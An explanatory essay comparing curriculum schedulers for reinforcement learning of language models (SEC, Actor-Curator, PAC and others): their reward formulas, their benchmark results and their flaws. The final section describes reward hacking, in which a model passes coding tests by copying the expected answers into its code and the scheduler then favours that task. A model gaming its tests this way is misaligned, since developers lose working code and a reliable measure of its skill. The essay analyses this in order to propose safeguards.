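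Chen and colleagues introduced Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC) in 2025, and *ACTOR-CURATOR* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The bandit's arms are categories of problem, such as difficulty levels. SEC updates a value Q for each category with the moving average from *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, using the mean absolute advantage as the scheduler's reward. It then chooses a category with probability proportional to exp(Q / temperature) and picks a problem from it at random. A lower temperature concentrates training on the categories with the highest values.

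Gu and colleagues tested SEC on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, SEC scored 58.9%, compared with 44.7% for uniform sampling. On four other benchmarks, it was at most 1.1 percentage points better than uniform sampling, and on two of those it was worse. In *PAC*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that SEC raised the average scores of Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters by 3% to 9% in relative terms. Both groups were proposing rival methods, so they had less reason to tune SEC well.

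### What the advantage measures

With pass-or-fail scoring, the mean absolute advantage depends only on the share p of answers that pass. The scores have a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Each passing answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), and each failing answer has one of −p/√(p(1 − p)). Averaging their absolute values gives

p × (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) + (1 − p) × p/√(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

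This reward is 0 when all answers pass or all fail, and reaches its maximum of 1 when half pass. Gu and colleagues conclude that a scheduler with this reward favors problems with a success rate of 50%. Another method, PCL, explicitly targets that rate by training a second network to predict success rates and choosing the problems closest to 50%.

Here p is the rate in one group of answers, and it varies by chance from group to group. The last column of the next table averages over all possible groups of eight answers.

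| True success rate | 2√(p(1 − p)) at the true rate | Average reward with eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Problems with a success rate near 50% are often good ones to practise, because the model can solve them but not reliably. But the formula doesn't account for whether the success rate is changing. Suppose a coding task has a faulty test that passes half of all programs at random. The model can't improve on this task, but the scheduler still receives an average reward of 0.93 for it throughout training. Jungle planks, with success capped at 20%, would earn 0.67.

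If the model has mastered one of the other two tasks and solves the other, which is learnable, 10% of the time, SEC with a temperature of 0.5 would give 66% of the training to the faulty task, 24% to the learnable one and 10% to the mastered one. A scheduler can favor a task that the model can't learn from, as a curious agent can get stuck watching a noisy TV.

This happens because the advantage measures how strongly the answers change the model, not whether those changes are in the same direction. With a random grader, the changes cancel out over many groups, but each still counts towards the reward. The introspective learners in Linke's bandit avoided a similar problem by taking smaller steps when they could not improve. GRPO does nearly the opposite because it divides by the standard deviation. A random grader that passes half the answers therefore produces advantages of about +1 and −1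 at every step, however long the model has trained.

### Actor-Curator: scoring the change in the model

Gu and colleagues designed Actor-Curator to reward improvement directly. Its arms are individual problems, up to 30,000 of them, which is too many for a table of values. Instead, a second language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the curator, reads each problem and scores it. At each step, the program draws 2,048 problems at random, and the curator's scores determine which 256 of them the main model, the actor, trains on. For the first 20 steps, the program ignores the curator and samples uniformly.

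The actor writes eight answers to each problem and trains on them. The program then checks how much more or less likely the updated actor is to give the same answers. The curator's reward for a problem is based on

estimated gain = average of [(new probability of answer / old probability) × advantage]

where the advantage is the answer's score minus the average, without the division. If four of eight answers pass, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. Suppose the update makes each passing answer 10% more likely and each failing answer 10% less likely. The estimated gain is then half of 1.1 × 0.5 minus half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.05. In other words, the success rate appears to have risen from 50% to 55%.

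In the simplest form of the update rule, the new probability of choosing a problem is proportional to

old probability × exp(η × estimated gain / probability of selection)

where η is a step size. The full system trains the curator network to approximate this rule and limits how far its choices can move at each step.

The table shows the best score each model reached within 100 training steps. Zebra is a logic puzzle, ARC-1D requires finding the rule behind a pattern, and the last two benchmarks are sets of competition maths problems.

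| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-3B: uniform, Actor-Curator | Llama3.2-3B: uniform, Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.7%, 62.1% | 63.1%, 66.3% |
| Zebra | 35.1%, 37.6% | 44.5%, 47.1% |
| ARC-1D | 26.7%, 36.4% | 27.6%, 35.3% |
| MATH500 | 83.0%, 81.0% | 52.2%, 53.6% |
| AIME24 | 23.3%, 30.0% | 13.3%, 16.7% |

The gains on ARC-1D are large for both models. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the improvements there are two more correct answers for one model and one more for the other. Taking the best of several measurements also favours lucky results, especially on a test this small. Gu and colleagues report about 9% extra training time, but the figures they list for individual models and datasets average about 13%.

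The curator did worse when the researchers replaced its reward with the mean absolute advantage, which supports measuring improvement instead of the size of the update. However, rewarding improvement does not fully solve the problem of the faulty test, because the program estimates the gain from the same eight answers that the actor has just trained on. If four of them passed by luck, training will still make those four more likely and the other four less likely, so the estimated gain is again 0.05 although the true success rate is still 50%. Graves and colleagues found the same bias in prediction gain.

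Gu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, but in the proof they treat the updated actor as if it did not depend on the answers being averaged. Testing the updated actor on fresh answers, as self prediction gain does, would remove the bias but would require writing and grading many more answers.

They also prove a limit on how much reward an idealised version of the curator can lose by not always choosing the best available problem. Over T steps, the loss is at most proportional to T^(2/3) × V^(1/3), where V is the total change in the problems' values. If those values keep changing at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T, and so does the limit. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the values change more and more slowly.

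### PAC: adding a trend to the advantage

PAC, which Yu and colleagues at Alibaba published in August 2026, keeps the advantage but adjusts it for recent progress. Its arms are broad groups of problems. One experiment used nine, made up of three kinds of puzzle at three levels of difficulty, and the other used maths, code and logic. For each arm, the scheduler fits a straight line to the average score over the last 16 training steps. It divides the slope by the sum of the absolute slopes of all the arms to get a progress score between −1 and 1. The arm's reward is

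(1 + progress score) × mean absolute advantage

The scheduler uses Thompson sampling, as one of Linke's bandits did. It keeps a bell-shaped belief about the value of each arm, with a mean μ and a variance σ². After each step it updates the mean by

new μ = (μ/σ² + ρ × reward) / (1/σ² + ρ)

where ρ is the number of problems the arm received divided by an equal share. It then adds 0.02 to the variance, because old evidence goes out of date. It makes new draws from these beliefs for each of the 256 places in a batch. With an equal share of problems, the standard deviation of a belief settles at about 0.39. This is larger than most of the differences between arms, so every arm keeps getting some practice.

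The next table gives average scores over three runs. The puzzle scores are for problems harder than any in training.

| Tasks and model | Uniform | SEC | PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.255 | 0.267 | 0.302 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.331 | 0.340 | 0.369 |
| Maths, code and logic, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.435 | 0.472 | 0.517 |
| Maths, code and logic, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.556 | 0.578 | 0.600 |

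PAC has the highest average in every row, but the gains are uneven. In the third row, almost all the improvement over uniform sampling comes from logic, where the score rose from 0.640 to 0.888. The code score barely changed, and the maths score fell slightly. In the last row, nearly half the improvement comes from MATH500. The 32-billion-parameter model scored only 0.648 on MATH500 with uniform sampling, below the much smaller model's 0.727, so something may have gone wrong in those baseline runs.

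The window size also matters. The smallest model's average on the puzzles fell to 0.238 when the window was 4 steps instead of 16, and to 0.240 when it was 256 steps. Both are below the 0.255 from uniform sampling, which has no settings to tune.

Yu and colleagues say the trend was the most important component, because the average fell from 0.517 to 0.472 without it. But the results they list for the version without the trend match SEC's to three decimal places on all five benchmarks, even though the two methods choose tasks by different rules. Separate runs would almost never match this closely, so these may be SEC's own results. A version with the trend but without the advantage scored 0.502. The difference from the full system is about as large as the usual variation between runs, so the trend alone may work nearly as well as the two together.

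Training moved away from logic once the model had mostly learned it, with logic's share falling from about 60% at first to about 25% later. This would have happened without the trend, because in the paper's own figures logic's advantage score fell from 0.61 to 0.15, while maths and code ended at 0.33 and 0.30. By then the trend changed each arm's reward by no more than about 5%. The paper nevertheless also credits the trend with this shift, saying that logic's advantage score stayed comparable with the others and that a scheduler using only advantages would have continued to favour logic.

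PAC also still rewards a task that has stalled. When the progress score is zero, the formula leaves the advantage unchanged, so the faulty coding test still gets a reward of 0.93. A learnable task with a 10% success rate has an average advantage of 0.42. Its progress score can't exceed 1, so its reward can't exceed 0.84, which is less than the faulty test's. Multiplying the advantage by progress alone would reduce the faulty test's reward to about zero, but it would also remove the reward for tasks that improve too slowly for a 16-step window to detect.

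As in CURIOUS, when no task is improving, dividing by the total also makes chance variation as large as real progress. Some of this variation averages out over time, but until then it can still affect which tasks the scheduler chooses.

### Predicting progress on untried goals

Measuring progress separately for each task becomes impractical when there are thousands of tasks. In MAGELLAN, a 2025 system by Gaven, Carta and colleagues, a language-model agent instead predicts its own chance of success from the wording of a goal. It estimates progress as the absolute difference between its current prediction and one from an earlier version of the predictor. The agent can make this estimate even for goals it has never tried. If it has recently learned to grow one kind of plant, its predicted success may also rise for other plants, and it will try those next.

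This approach handles random outcomes better than the advantage does, because once the predictor has learned that a task succeeds half the time, both versions predict 50% and the estimated progress is zero. But the predictor can generalise wrongly. If two goals are worded similarly and only one is possible, the agent may expect progress on both until it has tried the impossible one often enough.

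*Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) also shares information between problems. It sorts them into a tree by how the model represents them internally, so that problems with similar representations are on the same branch. When the model answers a problem, the scheduler updates its estimates for the whole branch. The reward is the variance of the scores, p(1 − p), rather than a measure of progress, and it also peaks when the success rate p is 50%.

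In experiments with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on about 17,000 maths problems, the adaptive schedulers increased the share of problems that produced any learning signal by roughly 40% compared with uniform sampling. The models also improved faster on the training problems, but no scheduler was best on every separate benchmark. The tree-based one did well on science questions but worse on several English maths tests, and uniform sampling sometimes did as well as any other method.

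McKenzie and colleagues suggest that training with their scheduler gave the model skills that the benchmarks barely measured. They also tested a version that favours training problems similar to those in a chosen benchmark, and found that this changed what the model became good at. This version is useful if developers know what they want the model to do, but the chosen benchmark is then no longer an independent test. Neither the advantage nor learning progress measures whether a skill is worth having.

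### When the grader is wrong

All of these language-model schedulers depend on the grader, and different kinds of grading error affect them differently. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct answers at random. A task that the model has fully mastered then appears to have a 90% success rate, so its mean absolute advantage is 0.42 instead of zero, and SEC and PAC will keep training on it. A scheduler that follows the trend in success would eventually stop choosing the task, because a constant error rate doesn't affect the change in success rate once the task is mastered.

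A grader that the model can exploit is harder to deal with. Suppose the tests for a coding task accept any program that prints the expected answers, so the model can pass by copying those answers into its code. Over 16 steps, its success rises from 30% to 70% as it learns to do this, while its success on an honest maths task rises from 30% to 40%. If these are the only two tasks, their progress scores under PAC are 0.8 and 0.2, so the coding task's advantage is multiplied by 1.8 and the maths task's by 1.2. If the two advantages are similar, the scheduler gives the coding task more practice, which helps the model learn to copy the answers sooner.

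Once the model passes every test, the advantage on the coding task is zero and the scheduler moves on to other tasks, just as it would after real learning. Actor-Curator has the same weakness because it measures improvement with the same scores. MAGELLAN could make the problem worse by predicting progress on similarly worded goals that might have the same loophole. In each case the model does get better at passing the tests, so better protection against noise would not help.

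Gu and colleagues say their method is best suited to subjects with objectively checkable answers, such as maths and code. But an objective coding test can still accept programs that don't solve the problem. Yu and colleagues note that sparse or noisy scores might require a more robust way to estimate the trend. That would help with random errors, but not with tests that a model can exploit.

A better safeguard would be to measure progress on separate problems, using a different grader that doesn't share the first one's loopholes. Copied answers would then not increase the scheduler's reward. Target prediction gain already measures progress on a separate task, but Graves and colleagues found that it tends to be noisy and gives little guidance early in training, when the network can't yet improve on the target task. Developers could instead use the second grader only for occasional checks,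 and stop training on any task where the two graders' success rates begin to diverge.
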